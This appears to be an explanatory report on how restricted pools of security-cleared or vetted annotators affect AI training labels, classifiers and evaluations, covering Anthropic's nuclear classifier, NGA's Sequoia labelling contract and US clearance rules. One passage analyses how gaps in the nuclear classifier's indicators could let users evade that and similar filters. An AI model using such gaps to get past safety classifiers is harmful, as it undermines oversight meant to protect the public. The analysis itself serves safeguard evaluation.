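# Cleared and Vetted Annotators: How Restricted Labelling Pools Shape the Judgment of AI Models

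## Why some training and evaluation data is labelled only by approved people

AI developers train and test their models partly on human judgments. An annotator looks at an answer, an image or a conversation and labels it as, for example, harmful or harmless, damaged or intact, or better or worse than the alternative. Almost anyone can label most material, and developers find annotators through crowdwork platforms and contractors. For some material, developers may use only a restricted pool of people who have a security clearance, a professional licence or special permission. Such pools are small, and their members often share training, employers and sources of information. If they also share mistakes, a model trained on their labels can learn them.

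Telling dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones is one such task. In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear arsenal, to find out whether its Claude models could help someone build a bomb. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of indicators for separating worrying conversations from ordinary talk about reactors, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. Its staff used example prompts from the NNSA to generate synthetic test prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.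 The agency then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about three quarters of the test prompts concerned weapons, which leaves perhaps 80 harmless ones. With so few, the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 4%. By 21 August 2025, when Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) covered the announcement, the classifier was running on a limited amount of real traffic and had falsely flagged people who were only discussing events in the Middle East.

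Anthropic could spot that mistake because anyone can recognise a conversation about the news. The opposite mistake is harder to find. The NNSA supplied the indicators and the example prompts, and it also checked the labels. If nobody there thought to list a line of questioning that would help a bomb-maker, the agency's check could miss it too, and outsiders would struggle to notice the gap because they aren't allowed to see the underlying material.

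### The path of a label

Labelling has several steps before it affects a model, and a pool's habits can enter at each one. The first is deciding who may join the pool. Commercial developers choose their own annotators, and that choice affects the labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) identifies a clear selection effect in OpenAI's practice of picking evaluators who agreed with its researchers. For classified work, a government also has a say. Under its contract terms (NGA, 2025), the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sponsors contractors' access to its most sensitive material "at its sole discretion", so a contractor cannot widen the pool just by hiring.

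The designers next write guidelines that define each label and settle borderline cases. Annotators then label items one by one. The last step, aggregation, combines several labels for the same item into one, and may use a majority vote, an average or a senior reviewer's ruling.

*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for systems that grade computer-using AI agents, is a well-documented example of labelling in an unrestricted field. Six graduate students in computer science judged recordings of agents at work. Three of them independently labelled each recording and wrote down their reasons, and three experienced researchers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours and produced gold labels, the answers treated as correct when scoring a grading system on the benchmark. The procedure is careful, but the researchers reviewed a label only when the annotators disagreed. If all three annotators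 agreed on a wrong answer, only a second check on a harder subset could catch it.

The labels then go into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators judge a model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two. Developers fit a reward model to those choices: a second model that gives any output a score. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. In the account of Casper and colleagues, put here in simpler notation, fitting means choosing the reward model's internal settings $\phi$ so that this total is as small as possible:

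$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(y_i,\; s_\phi(x_i)\big) + C(\phi)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ examples, $y_i$ is the human feedback on it, $s_\phi(x_i)$ is the reward model's score, and $d$ is a penalty for any mismatch between score and feedback. The last term discourages needlessly complicated solutions. No term measures whether the feedback is correct. If annotators share a bias on one class of examples, the reward model fits best by learning that bias, and the next stage of training pushes the main model in the same direction. Errors that differ from person to person tend to average out over many examples, but errors that members of a pool tend to make on the same items do not.

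RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning, in which a model learns to follow requests, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. These verifiable tasks reduce the dependence on human opinion in mathematics and coding, but they help less with questions such as whether a conversation is dangerous, because no program can check the answer.

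Human labels also influence models through AI judges, which are models that grade other models' outputs. *PRISM* (2026), a project on recovering a model's instructions from its internal activity, used labels from members of one related research lab to calibrate both its grading rubric and its judge. A few colleagues can thus set the standard that a judge applies to any number of outputs.

The last step is evaluation, which people from the same profession often do too. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) tested a small military language model on four sets of questions. Three US Army officers with a combined 45 years of experience vetted three of the sets, which had 180, 446 and 5,000 questions. An AI judge graded the answers. The company keeps the questions secret on national security grounds but offers an audit to any member of the US military or civil servant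 who asks. This is a real check, but it isn't open to foreign officers or academic critics. If the same pool labels both the training and test data, a model that has learned the pool's errors is marked correct for repeating them.

### Grounds for restriction, and what a clearance certifies

There are four main reasons to close a labelling task to outsiders. The most obvious is that the material is classified. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) noted that a US national security memorandum of October 2024 called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Only people with the right clearance can take part in those tests.

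Hazardous technical knowledge can be public. The steps for making a pathogen spread more easily may be scattered across published papers, but a dataset that gathered them and marked which ones work would be dangerous, so developers restrict such data to a few vetted specialists. Other material is illegal to possess. A company that collected images of child sexual abuse to train a detector would be committing a crime in most countries, so the police and the few organisations with legal permission do the labelling. Professional licensing is the mildest of the four. A hospital that wants to know whether a model reads X-rays correctly will want to compare its readings with a licensed radiologist's, and privacy law may prevent anyone else from seeing the patient's record.

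A cleared annotator is someone whom a government has approved to see classified material. A domain-vetted annotator is someone whom a project has admitted for proven expertise or a professional licence. One person can be both, or either without the other. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995 and the American Presidency Project reproduces, made access to classified information depend on a favourable background investigation, a need to know the material and a signed nondisclosure agreement. It did not require skill at judging the material, so employers who want both clearance and expertise have to ask for both. One advertisement for a manager to train image annotators, *Training Manager / Computer Vision Annotation (Secret)*, lists a deep understanding of satellite and radar imagery and, as a separate requirement, an active Secret clearance.

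For overhead imagery, the restriction may have little to do with the difficulty of the work. In *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), 187 people labelled building damage in pictures from drones, aircraft and satellites. Of these, 172 were high-school students and seven were in middle school. The students received guest lectures and community service hours in return. Enabled Intelligence's job advertisement for a *Geospatial AI Data Annotator* offers $20 to $24 an hour for labelling geospatial data, some of it classified, and requires US citizenship and eligibility for a Top Secret clearance. That pay does not suggest a search for rare expertise, and the job differs from the students' work mostly in who may look at the data.

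### What the annotators are there to do

Whether a label is wrong depends on what the annotator was supposed to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that developers tend to mix. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment, give evidence about something, or hold authority of their own.

Some annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to label themselves. OpenAI's researchers, for example, said they were aligning InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants for the labelling work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In this kind of work, a label is an error if it differs from what the designers would have said. Suppose a developer's policy is to flag every request for the dimensions of a weapon part, and an annotator with a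 clearance lets one through because she knows the figure has been in library books for decades. Even if she is right about the books, her label is an error, and the designers can overrule her without giving a reason.

Labels used as evidence are different, because whether they are correct doesn't depend on what the designers think. Coyne gives the example of judging whether a model has stated the correct dose of a medicine. If five physicians approve a dose that harms patients, all five labels are wrong despite their agreement, and a designer who overrules them on a hunch may be wrong too. Annotators can also provide evidence about what a community believes, such as whether people find a phrase offensive, and the natural method then is to sample that community.

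In the authority role, annotators vote on how a model should behave, like a small legislature. Coyne asks, for example, whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne wants democratic input on whether the model should take a stance. An annotator who votes for declining to answer has not made a mistake, but the developer has if it recruits all the annotators from one profession or excludes those who disagree with the rest.

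A restricted pool can fill the first role well, because an agency can choose people who will apply its list faithfully and brief them until they do. It can fill the second role when the question is factual, since Coyne accepts that a need for expertise can justify excluding others. This holds only to the extent that the entry requirement selects for knowledge of the fact in question, and a background check does not. A restricted pool hardly fits the third role. On Coyne's account, annotators get their authority from being a random or representative sample of the population, and a pool of citizens whom investigators have approved and an agency has sponsored is not such a sample.

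Officials have authority because they answer to an elected government, but that authority belongs to their office. An official who labels data on the government's behalf is applying the government's judgment, just as an annotator in the first role applies the designers' judgment.

The roles also affect how to interpret inter-rater agreement, which measures how closely annotators' labels match, usually with a correction for chance. Coyne considers agreement a reasonable check on extension and on factual evidence, because it suggests that people are converging on a real standard. That inference is weaker in a restricted pool, where people can agree because they took the same courses and read the same reports.

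Anthropic's account of the nuclear classifier leaves unclear whether the NNSA's staff were judging if a prompt matched the agency's concerns or if it would help someone build a weapon. The agency could hardly be wrong about its own concerns. But if the staff were judging whether a prompt would help build a weapon, they were giving evidence, and they could all have been wrong. Coyne calls presenting one role as another "misattribution" and warns that it can obscure who is responsible when a model does harm, because a company can say that it deferred to independent experts when those experts were applying instructions.

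### The missing measurement

Searches of computer science preprints found no public study that measures how cleared annotators change a language model. Agencies may have done such work internally without publishing it. Two public studies come close. FitzGerald and colleagues had officers vet their tests, but they generated the training data with language models and did not have a second pool vet the same questions. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, built a defence model from 8,119 public military and government documents, but no human choices went into their preference data. An automated pipeline produced the preferred answers, and another language model wrote worse versions for comparison.

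*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) is better set aside, although it seems to be the closest work on this subject. It describes a reward model trained on 12,340 expert choices between strategic plans. The paper reports assembling 2 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and then training on 2.048 trillion, which would mean going through the same material about a thousand times. It also reports no comparison between its experts and any other group of annotators.

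Secrecy explains only part of the gap, since open research is also patchy about annotators. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers usually reported how annotators were recruited and how much data they labelled, but often left out their training, their backgrounds and how far they agreed with each other. Companies can be even vaguer. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) recounts that Anthropic's researchers described the age, race and education of their annotators in 2022. For Claude 3, two years later, the company said little more than that it works with several data work platforms.

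In a direct test, cleared and uncleared annotators of equal skill would label the same items. Researchers would train one copy of a model on each set of labels, then score both copies against facts that neither group had supplied. But uncleared annotators are not allowed to see the restricted items. Researchers could use unrestricted proxy items instead, but the test's validity would then depend on how closely these resembled the restricted ones.

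The remaining evidence is indirect. Contracts, job advertisements and company announcements can establish who labels what, but not how this affects a model. Workforce statistics and opinion surveys can show how a pool differs from the public in background or politics, though those differences may not affect the labels. Experiments that change the annotators and keep the items the same come closest to showing cause and effect, but their subjects are mostly crowdworkers and students. Panels of physicians or other specialists who rate AI answers show how much vetted people agree, but not whether they are right. Accuracy can be measured only where the correct answer is already known or later becomes known, as with some test questions and forecasts, and some of those records come from intelligence analysts. Fieldwork inside agencies and official inquiries can trace how a whole group of cleared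 people came to hold the same wrong belief. Because inquiries begin with a failure, however, they cannot show how often cleared people agree and are right.

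## What is on record about programmes that use restricted pools

Sequoia, a labelling contract of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), is the programme with the fullest public record. The agency analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the military and the intelligence services. When it invited bids in September 2024, it capped orders at $708 million over up to seven years and called the contract its largest labelling effort to date (NGA, 2024). Actual spending could be much lower. Only one company could win the contract, so one employer and its partners may supply these labels for years.

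### Labelling for Maven

Sequoia's best-known customer is Maven, a military programme whose software finds, classifies and tracks objects in satellite and aerial images. The agency took Maven over from the Defense Department in 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*. Sequoia also covers software that processes text and automates office work. The agency posted the full request for bids on a classified website, so outsiders cannot read any quality standards it sets for the labels.

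Scale AI, a large data-labelling company in San Francisco, did this work for Maven before Sequoia. NGA's *Contract Announcements* lists a one-year, $24 million contract with Scale in July 2024, then the award of Sequoia to Enabled Intelligence on 25 September 2025. Enabled Intelligence is a startup in Falls Church, Virginia. Its partners on the contract include the defence manufacturer BAE Systems and the satellite company Vantor.

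Bloomberg visited the startup in its early days, when it had 25 staff, and watched a 25-year-old annotator outline a Tupolev Tu-160 heavy bomber on a Russian base in an overexposed satellite image. He drew hundreds of such outlines a day to train an algorithm for a US intelligence agency. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, said in Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI* that it will also label coastlines, storm damage and wildfire effects under Sequoia.

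In Coyne's terms, these labels are evidence. If the object on the runway were a good decoy and the annotators' training had never covered decoys, they would probably all label it a bomber, and their agreement would look like competence.

Kant told Observer that 60% of the company's more than 130 employees are neurodivergent, a term that covers autism and other differences in how people think and learn. He credits them with intense focus and a talent for spotting patterns. The company replaced résumés and interviews with online assessments. In April 2024 it announced a plan with Melwood, a nonprofit that trains people with disabilities, to recruit and train 100 neurodivergent data analysts. Candidates attend a week-long labelling boot camp, and a paid internship is available. Graduates could then obtain a TS/SCI clearance (Top Secret, with access to specially protected intelligence), according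 to ClearanceJobs' *Enabled Intelligence Plans to Hire and Train 100 Neurodiverse AI Data Analysts* (2024).

This recruitment could make the pool more varied than most cleared workforces. The annotator whom Bloomberg met had dropped out of college and had most recently bagged frozen groceries. An official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told Bloomberg that, according to research, autistic intelligence officers are less prone to cognitive bias. But even careful individuals can share a mistake if they all learned from the same slides what a bomber looks like. The pool is also uniform in other ways. In *Enabled's expert team and innovative AI tools*, Enabled Intelligence advertises a workforce made up entirely of US citizens. *Seekr & Enabled Intelligence tie up on AI data scrutiny* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that some are former military personnel or geospatial analysts.

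The size of the pool is uncertain. Enabled Intelligence doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November. If the figure of 130 staff includes those hires, about three quarters of them had been there for only a few weeks. People who start together and take the same course are likely to pick up the same habits, and there would have been few experienced colleagues to correct them. A year later the company had 150 employees in Virginia, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026). Neither total separates annotators from managers and engineers, or Sequoia staff from those who work for commercial clients, and the partners may add more people.

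The only published evidence on quality is an accuracy figure of about 95%. It appears in Newsroom America, in IC News' *Enabled Intelligence partners with Seekr on NGA, other IC contracts* and in Edwards (2026), *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*. Edwards links to a blog post by Seekr, Enabled Intelligence's business partner. None of these reports identifies a test set, breaks down the errors or gives a figure for inter-rater agreement.

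Accuracy on each aircraft type matters more than overall accuracy. If 300 of 10,000 aircraft belong to a rare type, and annotators label all 300 as a more common type but get everything else right, their accuracy is 97%. That is better than the advertised figure, but a model trained on their labels will never learn to recognise the rare type. If the gold labels come from senior colleagues who make the same mistake, the annotators' measured accuracy rises to 100%.

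Part of the checking is now passing to software. On 27 August 2026 Enabled Intelligence announced that Seekr, an AI company, would join its government programmes as a subcontractor. Seekr is to build AI agents that speed up labelling and quality assurance, and it promises quality checks at every step in its blog post *Explainability Starts at the Label* (2026). If Seekr trains the agents on Enabled Intelligence's past labels, they will tend to pass the mistakes its annotators usually make and to query the one annotator who sees something different.

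Lagonsin reported that when the two companies first partnered in July 2026, they promised customers a chain of custody linking each label to an identified worker. With such records and some items labelled by several people, the agency could work out which annotators tend to make mistakes on the same images. It would still need a source of correct answers from outside the company, such as later photographs or reports from the ground.

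### Training on classified data

Maven's vision models are trained on labelled images, whereas the large language models on the Pentagon's classified networks have so far used classified material only to answer questions about it. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified material. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a model would be trained on the data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance.

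Training of this kind could give a model the habits of a restricted pool even if nobody labelled anything. The likely material includes surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, whose cleared writers have already decided what to mention, what to leave out and how confident to sound. A model that learns to predict such text learns those choices along with the facts. Most of the engineers who would normally check training data for faults could not read this material.

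The official said the Pentagon would first test how well models perform after training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. This would be a reasonable trial of the method, but it would provide little evidence about errors specific to the classified reports because it would not use those reports.

The agreements the Pentagon has announced since then cover using models on classified networks, not training them there. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that it signed deals with seven companies on 1 May 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had fallen out with the department over limits on military use. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a senior official said that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September.

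Companies also have their own cleared staff. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists keeping cleared OpenAI personnel "in the loop" as one of its safeguards. If those employees judge whether the model's answers on classified networks are acceptable, they are also a restricted pool, and a small one if few OpenAI staff hold clearances. But "in the loop" could equally mean that they keep the software running.

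The contracts contain little about who judges the outputs. The Intercept used a lawsuit to obtain more than 400 pages of paperwork on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Many of the pages are heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one legible clause calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was the department's draft and that it rejected the wording. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Whichever account is right, the clause shows how a customer's wishes could reach the labels. To reduce refusals,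 a developer needs examples in which someone has marked a refusal as a mistake. Annotators who marked refusals this way for the Pentagon would be extending the department's judgment, in Coyne's sense.

### Nuclear experts and other government testers

The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration is the only programme here with published error rates. As Axios pointed out, it missed 5.2% of the weapons prompts in the test, or roughly a dozen. The published results don't show whether these misses were scattered across many topics, which would mean some random error, or mostly involved one line of questioning, which would mean a blind spot that a patient user could find.

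The procedure also limits what the percentages can show. The agency's staff could see the classifier's results when they checked the labels, and may have gone along with them in borderline cases. This is a weaker check than having several experts label the prompts separately without seeing those results. Anthropic then refined the classifier in response to the agency's comments and repeated the cycle. Repeated rounds with the same reviewers improve the classifier's agreement with them, which is also what the final percentages measure.

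Two later observations came from outside this loop. First, some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier caught them. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were. The testers were at least a different group from the agency's experts, although people at an AI company may think of the same obvious attacks. Second, ordinary users' conversations about news from the Middle East set off false alarms, which disappeared when a second system reviewed several flagged conversations together. The experts' test, with its clear-cut examples, had not revealed this weakness.

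Anthropic does not say how many government experts wrote the indicators or checked the labels, or how often they disagreed. These omissions could matter beyond Anthropic, which planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the agency. If they all start from the same list of indicators, a gap in the list becomes a gap in every company's filter, and the same user could evade all of them.

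Other government testers look for weaknesses in models without supplying labels in bulk. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access to its systems at several stages of development. The company valued their expertise in national security. Such testers influence a model through what they report, since a developer can fix only the weaknesses that somebody finds. Having teams in two countries is better than having one, though allied agencies may well read the same assessments and worry about the same threats.

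Tests for biological and chemical risk depend on specialists for a similar reason. A layperson cannot tell a workable procedure from a plausible but useless one, so a specialist has to grade the answers or write the rubric for an AI judge. Developers publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. To judge how reliable a result is, readers would need to know how many specialists graded each answer, how often they disagreed, and whether they had also written the rubric.

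### Illegal images and cryptographic weaknesses

The law limits who may test whether an AI model can produce images of child sexual abuse. A developer that runs such a test risks committing a crime if the model produces one. In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers.

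Authorisation makes the testing lawful, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure. A synthetic image can be hard to judge because the person in it is not real and has no true age. The gold label can only be the testers' opinion of what the image shows. Outsiders cannot lawfully look at the image to check that opinion, so if the testers all tended to judge too strictly or too leniently, it would be very hard to detect.

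Cryptography may soon have a restricted pool. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

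A small team would be less of a problem here than in the nuclear case, at least for deciding whether an attack works, because someone can often settle that by running the attack or checking a proof. It is harder to check a judgment that a weakness poses no immediate threat, or that a user's question about a cipher is dangerous enough to block. If the same few people make those judgments and the companies train safeguards on the results, the team's priorities will determine which questions a model refuses, and academic cryptographers will see the refusals but not the reasons for them.

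### Why the effect on models stays unknown

These records leave little doubt that restricted pools exist and that their judgments reach working systems, but they cannot show how the same models would have turned out with other annotators. If a Maven model overlooks a certain type of aircraft, the annotators may have mislabelled it, the training images may have been blurred, or the type may have been too rare for the model to learn. A contract award, a headcount and an accuracy figure of 95% are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

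When Sequoia's labelling passed from Scale AI to Enabled Intelligence in 2025, the agency could have asked both workforces, which were recruited and trained differently, to label the same few thousand images, and then trained a model on each set. Differences between the two models would have shown how much the choice of contractor matters. The comparison would still have missed errors common to both workforces, such as any that came from relying on the same government reference material. If the agency ran such a comparison, it has not published the result.

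Enabled Intelligence's commercial work could also be used to compare its annotators with outsiders. This work makes up less than half of the company's business, and some of it may involve images that uncleared people can lawfully see. Outside annotators could label those images too. The images would serve as proxies for classified ones, provided that the company gave both jobs to the same staff and trained them in the same way.

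The table sets out what is public about each programme and what is missing.

| Programme | Who labels or tests | Number of people | Published accuracy or agreement | Missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, including Maven | Staff of Enabled Intelligence and its partners | 150 employees in Virginia, not all of them annotators | About 95% accuracy; no agreement figure | Guidelines, source of gold labels, types of error |
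| Pentagon plan to train on classified data | Cleared authors of the source material; any annotators unknown | Unknown | None | Whether training has begun, who would judge the results |
| Nuclear classifier | Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration, with prompts generated by Anthropic | Unknown | 94.8% of weapons prompts caught, no false alarms in testing; no agreement figure | Types of prompt missed, disagreements among experts |
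| Government testing of Anthropic's models | Teams from the US and UK institutes | Unknown | None | How far the two teams' findings overlap |
| UK testing for child-abuse images | Developers and child-protection bodies that ministers designate | Unknown | None | How testers settle borderline cases |
| Cryptography research | A small team coordinating with the NSA, if the companies agree | Unknown | None | Who would join, how they would rate a weakness |

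## Who gets into the pool: clearance rules, workforce figures and opinion surveys

Enabled Intelligence and the other organisations in these programmes publish little about their individual annotators. But the US government publishes its rules for granting clearances and some statistics on the people who hold them. Political scientists have also surveyed military officers and officials, groups in which clearances are common.

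This material bears on three separate claims: that cleared people differ from the public in their backgrounds and careers, that they hold different opinions, and that they label the same items differently. Only a difference in labels can change a model.

### How vetting works

Candidates for a US security clearance need a government agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified material. They fill in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts and drug use, and investigators check the answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Most agencies then decide whether to approve their own employees.

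Vetting keeps shaping the pool after people join, because approval can be withdrawn. The government used to reinvestigate people every few years, but it is moving to continuous vetting, which relies on automated checks of police and other records. Aftergood (2021), in *Transforming Security Clearance Policy*, reported that agencies had enrolled more than two million people, nearly half the cleared population. An annotator who gets into trouble with the police can lose access.

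Officials decide clearances using thirteen guidelines, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in December 2016 as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. They weigh the whole record and can overlook a problem that is old, minor or outside the person's control, such as debts from a medical emergency. The table gives a plausible side effect of each requirement that seems likely to matter for annotators.

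| Requirement | What officials want | What else it may select for |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | A job that needs access | People who already work for the government or its contractors, or know someone who does |
| Citizenship and loyalty | US citizenship, with rare exceptions, and no conflicting allegiance | People who grew up and went to school in the United States |
| Foreign ties | No relatives, friends or property abroad that a foreign government could exploit | People with few foreign relatives |
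| Finances | No serious unpaid debts or unexplained wealth | People with steady incomes, or with families who can help in a crisis |
| Drug use | No recent illegal use, including marijuana | People who are cautious about rules, or who planned a government career early |
| Polygraph, for some posts | No sign that the person is hiding something | People who stay calm under questioning and will put up with intrusive questions |
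| Waiting | Time to complete the checks | People who can afford to wait, or who already hold a clearance |

The side effects are inferred from the rules, and the published figures are too limited to test them. According to Aftergood, ODNI redacted even the percentage of refusals in its clearance report for fiscal 2019. Even if published, refusal rates would miss everyone who never applied, whether because they expected to fail or did not want to work for an intelligence agency.

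The rule on foreign ties could matter most for labels, at least where the material is in a foreign language, because it makes approval harder for some of the people who know the language best. Someone who grew up speaking a dialect of Arabic at home is likely to recognise its slang and sarcasm, but may also have relatives abroad who complicate her clearance. Someone with no family abroad who learned Arabic in a military classroom avoids that problem, but if most of the pool learned it that way, they could all mistake the same joke for a threat. Officials consider which country is involved and how close the relationship is, so having family overseas does not automatically bar an applicant.

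Waiting times are uncertain because the official figures have been wrong. GAO found errors in 86% of the timeliness figures it analysed, and a third were out by 20% or more. A faulty calculation method caused most of the errors, and much of what the government told Congress and the public about 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. A long wait gives employers a reason to hire people who already have a clearance, many of them from the armed forces or other contractors. That would make the pool more uniform even if the investigators did not intend it.

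This pressure may be easing. The clearance agency says AI is cutting background checks from months to hours, and an official described using it for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Faster checks would let contractors recruit more outsiders but would not change the guidelines on foreign relatives or debts.

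### From four million people to one vacancy

In fiscal 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information. That was 4.2% more than the previous year, and 2.9 million of them had access, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021). The number eligible had peaked at 5.1 million in 2013.

That count is now seven years old and best used as a rough guide to scale. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* explains that the law requires ODNI to report on clearances every year, but the data behind such reports can be poor. GAO checked 305 statistics from seven agencies that together report on more than 90% of clearance holders, and found 191 inaccurate or incomplete. Most of the inaccurate ones were off by at least half. The statistics covered individual agencies in one quarter of 2024, so they do not show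 that the national total for 2019 was wrong, but they are a reason to be careful with both that total and newer ones.

Few of the four million people with clearances could do any particular annotation job. About a third of clearance holders, or 1.36 million people, could see Top Secret material at the start of fiscal 2016, according to *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*, from the Federation of American Scientists. Employers then add their own requirements.

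The defence contractor BlueHalo, for example, advertised a vacancy titled *Annotator in Annapolis Junction, Maryland*, for someone to label a customer's data to train and evaluate analysis software. BlueHalo required an active TS/SCI clearance with a polygraph, and experience with annotation, a related mission and the customer's own missions or data. It also wanted a score of 3/3 on the Defense Language Proficiency Test or a similar test. Level 3 on the government's scale means professional working proficiency.

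Suppose, for illustration, that one in five Top Secret holders has the right access and polygraph, one in a hundred of those has the language, one in ten of those has worked on the mission, and one in ten of those has annotated data. The 1.36 million holders would shrink to 272,000, then 2,720, then 272, then about 27.

The real number is probably higher than the multiplication suggests, because the requirements tend to go together. A military linguist can learn a language at the Defense Language Institute in California, get a clearance for the next posting and gain mission experience there. That one career covers nearly everything on BlueHalo's list. The overlap also makes the pool's members more alike, since many of them will have come through the same school and the same few offices.

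BlueHalo requires an active clearance, so it chooses from people whom an earlier employer sponsored. Enabled Intelligence's advertisement for geospatial annotators asked only for eligibility, so someone new to government work could be hired and vetted later. BlueHalo's annotators label data for training and evaluation, so the tests may not reveal a mistake that the annotators share.

### The intelligence workforce

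These counts do not include a demographic profile of the whole cleared population. The closest substitute is ODNI's *Annual Demographic Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024), which covers permanent civilian staff at the 18 US intelligence organisations. It leaves out contractors and military personnel, who may do much of the labelling. Readers also cannot convert its percentages into headcounts because, as the journalist Jonathan Landay noted, the size of the workforce is classified.

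In fiscal 2023, 26.7% of this workforce belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 39.5% of all federal employees. Women made up 41.6%, compared with 46.8% of the US civilian labour force. The category closest to annotation is "processing and exploitation", in which staff turn raw intelligence into a form that analysts can use. Minorities made up 21.7% of that category. Hispanic people made up only 3.5% of it, compared with 18.6% of the labour force. Women were also underrepresented. People with disabilities were overrepresented, which fits Enabled Intelligence's view that neurodivergent people can be especially good at such work.

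Vetting may explain part of this, but the figures do not separate its effect from that of other causes. Minorities made up 39.2% of applicants and 34.6% of new hires. People could have dropped out because of interviews, qualifications, the clearance process or a better offer elsewhere. Only 11 of the 18 organisations supplied data on applicants, and many people did not state their ethnicity. Women's low share had a different source, because they made up only 35.7% of applicants but a larger share of new hires.

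Diversity at each rank may affect labels more than diversity across the whole workforce. Minorities held 35.1% of posts in the lowest pay grades and 15.8% of senior posts. If senior staff write the guidelines and settle disagreements, a diverse group of junior staff could do most of the labelling while a much less diverse group decides which labels are right.

### Surveys of officers and the public

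The demographic figures support the claim that the intelligence workforce differs from the public in composition. It is harder to establish whether its members also think differently, because the surveys select people by profession, not by clearance. Military officers are the closest group with good data.

In 2022, researchers asked 137 mid-career officers at the US Naval War College and about 800 registered voters the same questions about two imaginary crises: a crowd threatening a state capitol after a disputed election, and a violent protest in a city centre. Across the two, 67% of the voters supported sending in the army, but only 23% of the officers did. The officers were more willing than the voters to give the police military-style weapons (64% to 53%), so they were not simply more lenient towards protesters. They were also much less willing to call on armed volunteers (6% to 37%).

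The researchers also varied whether the protesters were Democrats or Republicans, which had no significant effect on the officers and very little on the voters. The two groups were divided over the army's proper role. Among officers with more than twenty years' service, 13% supported deployment in the election crisis, compared with 28% of those who had served less. The gap was similar in the other scenario. A career in the military may change people's minds, or those who disagree may leave earlier. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

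Only about a fifth of the students the college invited took part, so the sample may overrepresent officers with strong views on the subject. Even so, a gap of more than 40 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

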